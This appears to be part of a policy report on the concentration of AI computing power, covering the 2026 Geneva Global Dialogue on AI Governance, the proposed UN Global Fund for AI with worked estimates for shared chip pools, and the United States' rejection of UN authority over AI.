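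It is hard to find a rule that the Safety Report has changed. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. These developments are consistent with the report's message, but companies and legislators had other reasons to act.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI concentration?

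The ozone panels reported to governments that had already agreed on limits and a date for reviewing them. The AI Panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments have no agreed limits to tighten. This could change, since the IPCC also published its first report before there was a climate treaty. In the meantime, countries can use the findings in their own laws, which may also build support for international rules. DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs partly because it faced the threat of strict American ones.

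Measurement is more promising. CFC producers reported their output through a trade association, using a system DuPont had helped develop, so negotiators knew roughly how much there was to cut. Estimates of AI compute still depend on public announcements and customs records. But few companies design and make the chips, so a similar system would at first need only those companies and the cloud companies that rent the chips out. Governments could require such reports, and the Panel could describe a common unit and method for them. IPCC authors did something comparable with the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* traces how a group of scientists developed the idea and gradually brought it into the IPCC's fifth assessment, which made it a standard measure.

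Affordable alternatives exist only for some purposes. A country that wants to translate health advice or write software can run an open-weight model on rented or modest hardware. But there is no comparable substitute for the chips used to train a frontier model, and cheaper chips would not help much if the leaders could buy more of them too.

Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". A similar alliance could form around spreading compute to more countries, because chipmakers and cloud companies want more customers. It would probably break up over any rule that reduced those companies' market shares. Developers of open-weight models and makers of rival chips would be more reliable allies, but they have less to offer than DuPont did.

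Participation by the main producers is the weakest of the conditions. The United States helped to lead the ozone talks, but it opposes a UN role in governing AI. Trade measures could not easily bring it into a treaty. Under the ozone treaty, members could shut out a non-member's CFCs because they had their own supply and substitutes were coming. Members of an AI treaty without the United States would mostly be customers for American-designed chips and models. If they copied Article 4 and banned imports from non-members, they would lose access to the technology they wanted. They could still bargain together as buyers, but sellers can easily find other customers while chips are scarce.

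### Agreeing on the facts

Ozone loss would have harmed Americans along with everyone else, but a lead in AI benefits the country that has it. An American official could accept every figure in the Panel's report and regard the US share of known computing power, 75%, as a success. Better measurement would not change that official's mind, because the disagreement is about who should hold the advantage. Even when governments had an agreed total for the carbon budget, they still argued over how to divide it.

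In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. Most members objected to killing whales at all, regardless of how many there were. Andresen and colleagues conclude that scientific advice has little influence when governments disagree strongly about values.

Part of the argument over AI concentration is still about facts. Researchers could find out whether dominant suppliers overcharge and how often foreign governments lose access to a model. A government that sees no harm in depending on these suppliers might change its policy after reading the findings. Evidence about dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, could persuade even the leading countries, since they would suffer too.

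However, rules against shared dangers can leave concentration unchanged or make it worse. Maxwell and Briscoe count the large chemical companies among the winners from the ozone treaty and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers, because the substitutes were much harder to make than the chemicals they replaced. In London in 1990, industrial countries agreed to the fund for developing countries and promised easier access to technology, but the final agreement did not require companies to license it. A treaty on AI safety could similarly favour the largest developers if no one else could afford to comply.

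## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

Delegations from most of the world's governments met at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created it as a forum for discussion rather than negotiation. Delegates held no votes and signed no agreements, and the two ambassadors who chaired the meeting later wrote a non-binding summary. Any effect on who holds AI capability will depend on what governments and companies choose to do afterwards.

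### Preparing the meeting

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) interpret the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move the discussion away from the Western governments that usually dominate it. IT-Online quotes Tammsaar calling for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

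Six months of consultations by theme and region began in January, and the organisers received 1,532 written submissions (United Nations, 2026). They grouped the seven subjects listed in Resolution 79/325 into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. A government representative and someone from outside government co-chaired each theme.

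Concentration was not a separate theme in Geneva. It fell mainly under AI divides, where discussion is usually about what some countries lack and less often about what others hold. Some submissions had asked for more attention to concentration. CFG, a European think tank, wanted the Dialogue to "treat compute concentration as a governance object". It argued that TSMC, ASML and NVIDIA answer neither to the state that uses a model nor to the state that trains it. That is overstated, since American export rules already limit where NVIDIA may sell, but rules about how people use AI would indeed not regulate the chip market.

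By contrast, CCIA (2026), a technology industry trade association, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Companies did not quite get this in the first morning's programme, where governments had two hours of plenary time and everyone else had one, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### How many people came

Tammsaar gave the highest attendance figure in his closing speech, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) used the same figure in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The co-chairs' own summary gives a lower figure, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tammsaar also gave the lowest figure, in a talk on 8 July summarised in the Global Network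 Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*.

| Source | Countries | People | What the figure probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, 7 July | Nearly 170 | Over 4,200 | Registrations |
| EEAS | Over 170 | Over 4,200 | Registrations |
| Co-chairs' summary | 163 | Over 3,000 | People who came |
| Tammsaar, 8 July | Over 100 | 2,200 | Unclear, perhaps a slip |

In his closing speech Tammsaar spoke of "registered participants", but the EU's diplomats left out the word "registered". The figures he gave the next day include the same count of 1,800 organisations as the speech, so 2,200 may be a mistake for 4,200, made by him or by whoever took the notes. The co-chairs' later figures are the best available.

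If all 163 delegations came from UN members, 30 members were absent. In that case, the delegations included at least 88 of the 118 countries that the advisory body had found to be in none of seven prominent AI initiatives.

### Capacity first or safety first?

Governments were the only group in the consultation to rank capacity-building first, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most other groups put safety first.

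The gap between poor and rich countries is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this split. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the people who put safety first therefore probably live in the same regions as the governments that did not. But a minister has to answer for missing power lines and untrained officials, while a digital rights group hears from people harmed by automated decisions.

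Governments also get money and training from capacity-building, while safety rules impose obligations on them. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summarized her position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said countries like his lack the scale of richer ones but must meet the same standards, so they either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

The two priorities overlap in testing. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Urvashi Aneja, who spoke at the Dialogue and also wrote about it, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that closing the divide and governing the risks are a single task, because countries with no say over AI are still exposed to its dangers. A government serves both priorities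 if it spends its capacity-building money on people who can test models rather than on getting more people to use chatbots.

### What speakers said about concentration

Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. Guterres said the concentration of AI power was one of the three main lessons of the Panel's report, along with the speed of development and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods.

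Ministers from developing countries discussed the concentration of AI capability on the second afternoon. Chad's minister said that very few people controlled the development of AI, and that this violated human dignity. Mozambique's minister, Américo Muchanga, warned that developing countries would fall further behind if access stayed with a few countries and "a handful of corporations". Uganda's minister pointed out that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Pakistan's minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that because others build and control the models, the benefits go to those who already have AI capability, while job losses, biased systems and new dependencies fall on the countries least able to cope with them. She wanted shared compute and progress on the proposed Global Fund for AI.

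Among the richer countries that spoke that afternoon, Italy was the most direct. Its state secretary for innovation, Alessio Butti, said the concentration of these technologies in a few companies and countries "is a risk for everyone", including those who are not left out. Russia's deputy minister complained that model developers, cloud providers and chipmakers sometimes restrict access, and offered Russian language models as an alternative. The minister also said Russia could create advanced models without any foreign components. This is doubtful because three foreign companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips.

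The United States, which had voted against appointing the Panel's members in February, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She did not mention concentration. She said that companies know the state of AI intimately and governments do not, so voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach to security that is agile enough to work. The Panel had described the same gap in knowledge as a problem for governments. Strickland also hoped for "the diffusion of the full AI stack across partner countries", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications. Countries that accept would get better access to AI but would depend on American suppliers for every part of it.

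Roberto Viola, a director-general at the European Commission, spoke for the EU. He described Europe's investments in public supercomputers and AI "gigafactories" and said he wanted the benefits of technology to reach all of humanity. In its written statement, the EU warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue advances at any cost. Viola offered to share Europe's experience of regulation but did not offer computing power to countries outside the EU.

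China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that in July Chinese Ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the "main channel" and defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In these statements, China objects to one country controlling access to AI, but not to two countries building most of the models. Free choice of products would also suit Chinese developers looking for customers abroad.

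Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that by his company's count, 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the South. He expected the Northern rate to be more than double the Southern one within a year. He wanted electricity, internet connections, training and models that work in more languages. These would help people in poorer countries and bring Microsoft customers, but a rise in use would not show that anyone else had gained control over AI.

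Tallinn said that frontier capabilities sit behind two gates: companies decide what to release, and the host country decides what the rest of the world may use. The American government had closed the second gate in June with its temporary order on Anthropic's newest models.

The head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership of governments, foundations and companies, presented a small attempt to get around both gates. The partnership had built a chatbot from open components, with a Swiss model, Finnish compute, Indian data and safeguards from an American non-profit. Such a chatbot would not match a frontier model, but no single company or government could withdraw it.

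### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar found four areas of "emerging convergence", and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces their wording. The first is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

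The summary contains the co-chairs' own observations and is "not a negotiated outcome document", according to the United Nations. It therefore carries less weight than even a General Assembly resolution, and no government has endorsed its wording. Diplomats may still cite it when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact.

The second point comes closest to addressing concentration. The co-chairs call sustained investment and access to technology "essential", but they do not say who has the technology or who should pay. None of the four convergences repeats the Compact's principle about concentrated capacity and market power, although Italy and several African countries had just raised the problem. The co-chairs have to report for everyone, including the United States, so they have good reason to choose wording that nobody will object to.

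According to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, five civil society coalitions wanted the co-chairs to make precaution the baseline for developing AI, to state that international human rights law already applies to it, and to list uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance. The four convergences include none of these requests, only the more general point about human rights.

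### The Dialogue of Dialogues and a shared test report

The organisers called the final plenary the "Dialogue of Dialogues" because it was meant to connect the many separate discussions of AI governance. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said that the G7, the G20 and others would keep holding their own meetings, and that every country could take stock of them at the yearly Dialogue.

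Chatham House uses the name for a broader approach, in which small coalitions work on a shared problem and others can adopt the results. It compares this with the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The comparison makes the Dialogue look stronger than it is, because the Dialogue has no treaty like those under which the aviation and health agencies set rules.

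Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, co-chaired the theme on safety and argued that countries can connect different approaches without adopting the same law. Chatham House credits Costa Rica with proposing the goal of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Interoperability means that different national rules can work together. The minimum would consist of shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages.

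Suppose a Costa Rican start-up makes software that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and flags the urgent ones, and wants to sell it in Chile too. Today each country might demand its own test, and the start-up would have to pay for both. Under the proposal, both countries would class the software as high-risk and accept the same test report. Suppose a laboratory in San José tests the software on 1,000 urgent cases in Spanish, and it misses 15. If Costa Rica allows up to 20 misses and Chile only 10, Costa Rica would approve the software and Chile would refuse it. Both would rely on the same report while keeping their own limits. If the start-up then improved the software so that it missed only 8, one new test would be enough for approval in both countries.

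Common tests could help small developers compete, because saving the cost of a second test matters more to a start-up than to Google. Large companies would also benefit, since they sell in the most countries. A regulator also needs staff who can tell a sound test from a poor one, and many countries have few such people. The proposal would leave the distribution of chips and data centres as it is, but it needs neither a treaty nor American or Chinese consent. Speakers as different as the Dutch digital minister and Microsoft's president supported the general idea.

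### Who got to speak

The programme gave governments three and a half hours of plenary time over the two days, or 77 seconds for each of the 163 delegations if shared equally. On the second afternoon the co-chairs had time for 27 delegations and apologised to the rest, who could email their statements for publication on the Dialogue's website. Strickland and Somalia's minister were among the speakers whose time ran out mid-sentence.

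Speakers in the thematic discussions had only slightly more time. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation and co-chaired the theme on AI divides, counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words in three hours. That averages about 280 words each, which allows a short prepared statement but little exchange.

Some participants from developing countries had help with travel. The UN lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as contributors. One of the German foundations, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, paid for flights, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. The UN's list does not include the United States, China or any AI company.

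Paying for travel does not help people who are refused visas. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and co-chaired the theme on human rights, named two people who had missed the meeting because of visa refusals, one of them an AI worker. The five civil society coalitions asked the secretariat to help with visas. Bonyo also said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, while some others had spent only €200, but she gave no source for these amounts.

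The coalitions called the Dialogue "an important start" but complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They wanted organisers to confirm speakers properly and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. At the Global Network Initiative's event on 8 July, some groups described the consultations before the meeting as "more monologue than dialogue". López acknowledged there that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar acknowledged the criticism that the organisers had not accommodated every member state.

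Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing the concerns of grassroots groups into a high-level forum, but they also object that speakers seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they described. Participants acknowledged that a few companies dominate AI, but did not ask what those companies, or the governments promoting them, should have to do. Researchers have already documented many of the harms, so Aneja and Gupta want the next Dialogue to set out clear expectations, such as mandatory disclosures by frontier developers. They recognise that the UN has no authority to enforce these, so they also suggest giving regulators practical tools, including standards for public procurement. Procurement standards are the more promising idea, because a ministry can refuse to buy an AI system from a company that discloses too little, whatever the UN's powers are.

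### Chief executives beside heads of state

ITU's annual AI for Good Global Summit ran from 7 to 10 July at the same convention centre, opening while the Dialogue was still in session. The summit is part trade fair and part conference, with exhibits, workshops and technical work on standards. Its main new feature in 2026 was the AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin had launched on 2 July.

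The Commission has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list heads of state or government from Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Singapore and other countries, alongside Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the UN's advisory body. All four companies are among the main suppliers or owners of AI compute. Every government could ask to speak at the Dialogue, but only a few sit on the Commission with the people who could send chips or cloud credits to a poorer country.

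At its first meeting, on 8 July, the Commission chose to focus on the 2.2 billion people still offline. Connecting them is worthwhile and requires little of the executives, who gain potential users without giving up any control. The Commission is modeled on an earlier ITU and UNESCO commission on broadband. Like the Dialogue, it cannot compel anyone to act, and its corporate members are unlikely to propose limits on their own market shares.

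Chatham House sees benefits in holding the Dialogue alongside the summit, since it saves money and the companies are already there, but it wants the Office to set up safeguards against undue corporate influence. Some participants at the Global Network Initiative's event worried instead that AI for Good was too disconnected from governance discussions, and they wanted developers to sit with policymakers.

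### One more meeting

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The US government will decide on the visas for that meeting. In his closing speech, Tammsaar asked participants to arrive with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". An online hub that the UN opened in May already lists more than 350 entries, but these include announcements and initiatives as well as commitments, so the total is not a measure of new promises.

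A safety co-chair relayed a proposal to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes. This would make the next report easier for delegates to use, but it would also give the organisers of a political meeting some influence over a scientific agenda. Tallinn doubted that a yearly schedule could work, since AI already changes every quarter.

The UN describes the Dialogue as a "recurring annual mechanism", but Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far mandated only the New York session. Any later meeting needs a new decision by the members, and the review of the Compact is the obvious occasion for it. Countries without frontier models have enough votes in the Assembly to continue the Dialogue even if the United States objects.

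## The proposed Global Fund for AI and the sharing of computing power

The Global Fund for AI is the UN's main plan for giving poorer countries some of what they need to build AI, including computing power. The idea was nearly two years old and still only a proposal when Pakistan's minister asked the Geneva Dialogue for progress on it.

### From a recommendation to a target of $3 billion

The advisory body recommended the fund in September 2024, and governments responded in the Global Digital Compact by asking for voluntary financing options. Guterres submitted these in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to support a first group of countries for two to four years. Over three years, that is about $330 million to $1 billion a year, almost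 the same as the advisory body's estimate. In New Delhi in February 2026, he settled on $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to the United Nations text of his speech.

The UN's progress tracker (*Objective 5.9*) marks the Compact's request as completed, because the Secretary-General only had to submit a report. The fund has moved more slowly. On 1 July, Guterres promised proposals on capacity "soon" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Five days later, he said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later that month in Shanghai, he again said "soon", according to the United Nations.

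In early September the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page listed the 2025 report but nothing newer about the fund. As of December 2026, no government, company or foundation has made a documented pledge to it. A donor may have pledged privately, but a fund seeking $3 billion would normally publicise its first contributors. From January, Guterres's successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

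### Who would get the money, and who would decide

The 2025 proposal sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few usable data sets and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. In tier 1, universities or ministries have some basic compute and are testing AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build their own large models. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, because private investors earn too little there to pay for the move.

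Guterres says these countries need a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which means enough skills, compute, data and models to begin experimenting, together with a national strategy and links to other countries. The proposal does not specify how many chips or trained people this would require, so it is hard to check whether $3 billion would be enough.

A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to create a separate $60 billion fund for the continent. The United Nations calculated that even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might not be covered by any recent announcement. Guterres also warned that several funds had been announced without a clear source of money, and his own proposed fund now lacks one too.

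A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the countries receiving help, and others would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess projects, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice. The proposal warns against an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but it has no rule to keep corporate donors off the steering committee. Contributions and the committee's decisions would be public, but financial reports would show only overall spending, so outsiders might not learn what each project cost.

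### Voluntary money

Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower.

His main precedent is Unitaid, a global health body that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. France and several other governments impose that charge by law, whereas a platform could decline to join the AI scheme or leave it after a bad quarter.

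The proposal's bond option has a similar weakness. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding over five years by selling bonds to investors and repaying them from donors' later contributions. Investors bought the bonds because governments had made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. AI development bonds would need similar pledges, so they could make donors' money available sooner but could not replace it. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt on condition that it spent an equivalent sum on AI. That would keep the money in the country, but the government would have no more to spend than before.

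The UN already has a small pooled fund for digital work, and its record is a useful guide to how willing donors are to contribute. According to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the fund had received $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026, more than two years after its launch. The Global Fund's target is about 350 times that amount. The Digital Cooperation Fund's donors are nine governments, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and three philanthropic organisations. They do not include the United States, China or any AI company.

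### How a shared pool of chips would work

Suppose ten countries set up a pool of 1,000 AI chips. The figures below are illustrative, scaled down from xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, or about $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

The countries would first have to buy or borrow the chips. Buying 1,000 would cost about $35 million, and probably more, since a small customer has less bargaining power than xAI. Delivery may also take longer, and shipping to some destinations would require an American export licence. The countries could instead borrow computing power by renting it from a cloud company, accepting donated credits or getting time on another country's machine. Borrowing is much faster than buying, but the lender can withdraw access.

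Next they would need a site with reliable power. The chips would draw 1.5 megawatts day and night, or about 13 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $2 million. The site would also need cooling, backup generators and a fast internet connection, which rules out many places in tier 0 countries. One country would have to host the machines for the other nine, and its government could cut off their access or search the data unless an agreement prevented it. Some members may have laws that keep health records from leaving the country.

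The pool's computing time would then have to be divided among its members. If the chips were usable 70% of the time, the pool would supply about 6.1 million chip-hours a year, or 610,000 per country. Adapting a medium-sized open-weight model might take eight chips for a week, which is 1,344 chip-hours. Each country could therefore run about 450 such jobs a year, and most tier 0 countries would have far too few trained users to run that many. Serving a model to the public continuously would use up the hours much faster. Equal shares would leave chips idle where there are few users, while a competition on merit would favour the members with the best universities. Guaranteeing each country a minimum and releasing its unused hours to the others would limit both problems.

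The computing pool also needs engineers to run it and researchers who can use it. The advisory body's plan for a capacity network included fellowships at universities and technology companies, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. Employers abroad can easily hire people trained this way. Guterres's 2025 proposal suggests incentives for graduates to stay and invitations to experts who have emigrated.

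Finally, the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. Replacing it every five years would cost $7 million a year, more than three times the electricity bill. The fund is meant to be time-limited and to support its first countries for two to four years, so they could be left with a machine that nobody had budgeted to replace. Even with regular replacement, a pool of constant size would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as recent sales, that share would fall by more than four-fifths in two years.

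### The regional pools proposed in Bridgetown

Participants at a UN-backed summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, made a similar proposal on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors. The summit also produced calls for a worldwide framework on AI risks and for more investment in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua does not give the size, location or budget of the pools.

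A regional pool makes particular sense for the Caribbean, where few islands could fully use 1,000 chips or easily spare the electricity to run them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A country in a shared pool would have to agree some of those terms with its neighbours, but that may still be easier than negotiating with a foreign cloud company.

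Some early efforts exist elsewhere. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions" and cites an African AI factory initiative, which develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. Local pricing protects a university with a budget in naira or shillings from a fall in the exchange rate, which can make a cloud bill unaffordable. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Chatham House gives no capacity figures for either effort and does not describe either as a running pool of chips shared by several governments. As of December 2026, no such pool is documented in Africa or Latin America. African leaders are clearly interested in AI. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that it was a central topic when they met in Nairobi in May.

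Guterres has had more success with a network of training and research centres. By July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated centres, including China, which had sponsored an Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024. Guterres said the network would share knowledge, promote cooperation and widen access to capacity-building. He did not mention computing power, which the advisory body had included in its own proposal for a network. Nominating an existing institute costs a government almost nothing, so the nominations give little indication of who would pay for chips.

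### What $3 billion could buy

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

| | Amount | Relative to the fund's $3 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Fund, commitments by March 2026 | $8.6 million | 0.3% |
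| Hardware of xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | $7 billion | 2.3 times |
| Private investment in AI infrastructure, 2025 | Nearly $500 billion | About 160 times |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | About $895 billion | About 300 times |

The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because its commitments run over several years and it may renegotiate some of them, while the $3 billion is meant as a start. But Anthropic is a single company, and even a $30 billion fund would be only 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

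If the UN spent the whole $3 billion on hardware at Colossus's prices, it would get about 86,000 chips. That is less than half of what xAI had in one place in March 2025, and roughly 0.5% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's analyst thought were operating worldwide at the end of that year. The American share of the world's compute would fall by less than half a percentage point. The fund could not pay for a competitive frontier model, since developers have larger and more numerous machines, which they constantly replace.

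The fund could do much more for individual countries. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. Divided equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. A country that spent 40% of its share on hardware could buy around 370 chips and have nearly $20 million left for power, data, salaries and training. That would be enough to adapt open-weight models to local languages, run them for hospitals or ministries, and test foreign models before the government buys them. This would be a large change for a country with almost no AI hardware, but it would barely change any worldwide measure of concentration.

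### Gifts from the companies that already lead

The 2025 proposal includes cash, but it would also match countries with companies that offer compute credits, training or other services at cost or below the market rate, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

McNeil objects that a fund that relies on the dominant technology companies for money or gifts in kind risks reinforcing the dependence it is supposed to reduce. For example, an agriculture ministry might use a year of free credits to build a service that advises farmers, using the donor's own databases and software tools. When the credits ran out, the ministry would have to pay the normal price or rebuild the service elsewhere. The gift may cost the company little, since spare capacity is worth much less to it than the list price. This is a prediction, as the fund has made no grants, but companies already give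 start-ups free credits partly in the hope that they will become paying customers who find it hard to leave.

The usual reply is that a country can benefit from AI without training a frontier model. A clinic that needs better translation into Tigrinya, for example, does not need a machine the size of Colossus. In the 2025 proposal, Guterres argues that adapting open models saves time and money, and that tier 0 and tier 1 countries may find it most workable to start with a little local compute and add cloud services.

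This is right about what most countries need, but it does not address McNeil's concern about who controls the service. It even supports his case, because if a few hundred chips are enough, a fund could buy them outright instead of accepting credits on a donor's terms. Credits would still be useful for short experiments, or while a country waits for its own machines. Contracts could limit dependence by letting users take their data and adapted models elsewhere, and by requiring long notice before a company withdraws.

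A country that owned its hardware would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips and new open-weight models. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Adapting someone else's model provides only part of that capacity, because the original developer has already chosen most of the training data.

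### What existing UN programmes have delivered

UN agencies have helped governments with AI for years, mostly through advice and training. UNESCO's readiness assessment helps a government review its laws, skills, research and infrastructure to find what is missing. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) offers a similar assessment and a broader survey of a country's AI landscape. ITU runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, though that figure does not measure what participants learned. In his 2025 proposal, Guterres called the agencies' initiatives "promising" and asked for more money and better coordination, but he gave no results for the UNESCO or UNDP programmes.

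His strongest figure comes from outside the UN. He wrote that more than 87% of the graduates of a German government training course for officials had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The proposal does not include the number of graduates or who did the counting. The figure is also hard to take literally, because no official implements a national strategy alone.

A related programme that UNDP runs with Gill's Office has clearer results. It helps governments build safeguards into digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, which AI services may later depend on. The Digital Cooperation Fund reports that nine countries are implementing the programme's framework and that 16 more have asked for support. Elsewhere in the same report, the Fund describes all 25 as governments "now building against the Framework", which overstates the progress of the 16.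 Nine is a respectable number for a programme with a funding target of $4 million for 2026, but it does not show whether people in those countries are better protected.

Chile shows how hard it is to attribute a policy change to an assessment. It was one of the first countries to complete UNESCO's assessment, and in 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment probably helped officials decide what to include in them. But Chile already had an AI policy, capable universities and a government interested in the subject, which most tier 0 countries lack.

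## The United States: control over access and rejection of UN authority

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (78/265), which encouraged governments to make AI safe and to help poorer countries benefit from it. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Eighteen months later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

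The United States elected Donald Trump between taking these two positions. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded the previous administration's main order on safe AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The change in the US position at the UN was also smaller than it looks, because Resolution 78/265 contained principles and created no institution, so the United States had not accepted UN authority over AI in 2024 either. But it did accept the Global Digital Compact that September, which included commitments to create the panel and the dialogue it now opposes.

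### The American objections and the replies

The United States forced a vote on the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach. Neither body can require anything of the United States, so the real worry is probably their influence on other countries. If the Panel popularized a risk category, other countries could write it into their laws, and American companies would have to comply with it there even though no American legislator had voted for it.

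The worry about authoritarian states is similar. China has two of the Panel's forty seats and one of 193 votes in the Assembly, which gives it little control over a scientific report. It would have more influence over a standard or a treaty, because it often votes with the developing countries that form the majority and own very little AI. The United States, whose territory holds about three-quarters of the known computing power, has a reason not to let those countries write the rules, whatever it thinks of China.

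Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, makes the fullest argument about innovation. The Compact encourages "digital sovereignty", which Helberg told the Financial Times would lead countries to invest in duplicate systems, according to Brussels Report (2026). He prefers "innovation sovereignty" and wants an American alternative to the Compact. Duplication would waste money, since few countries could keep a large data centre busy. But a country that relies on American suppliers instead needs to know that they will keep supplying it.

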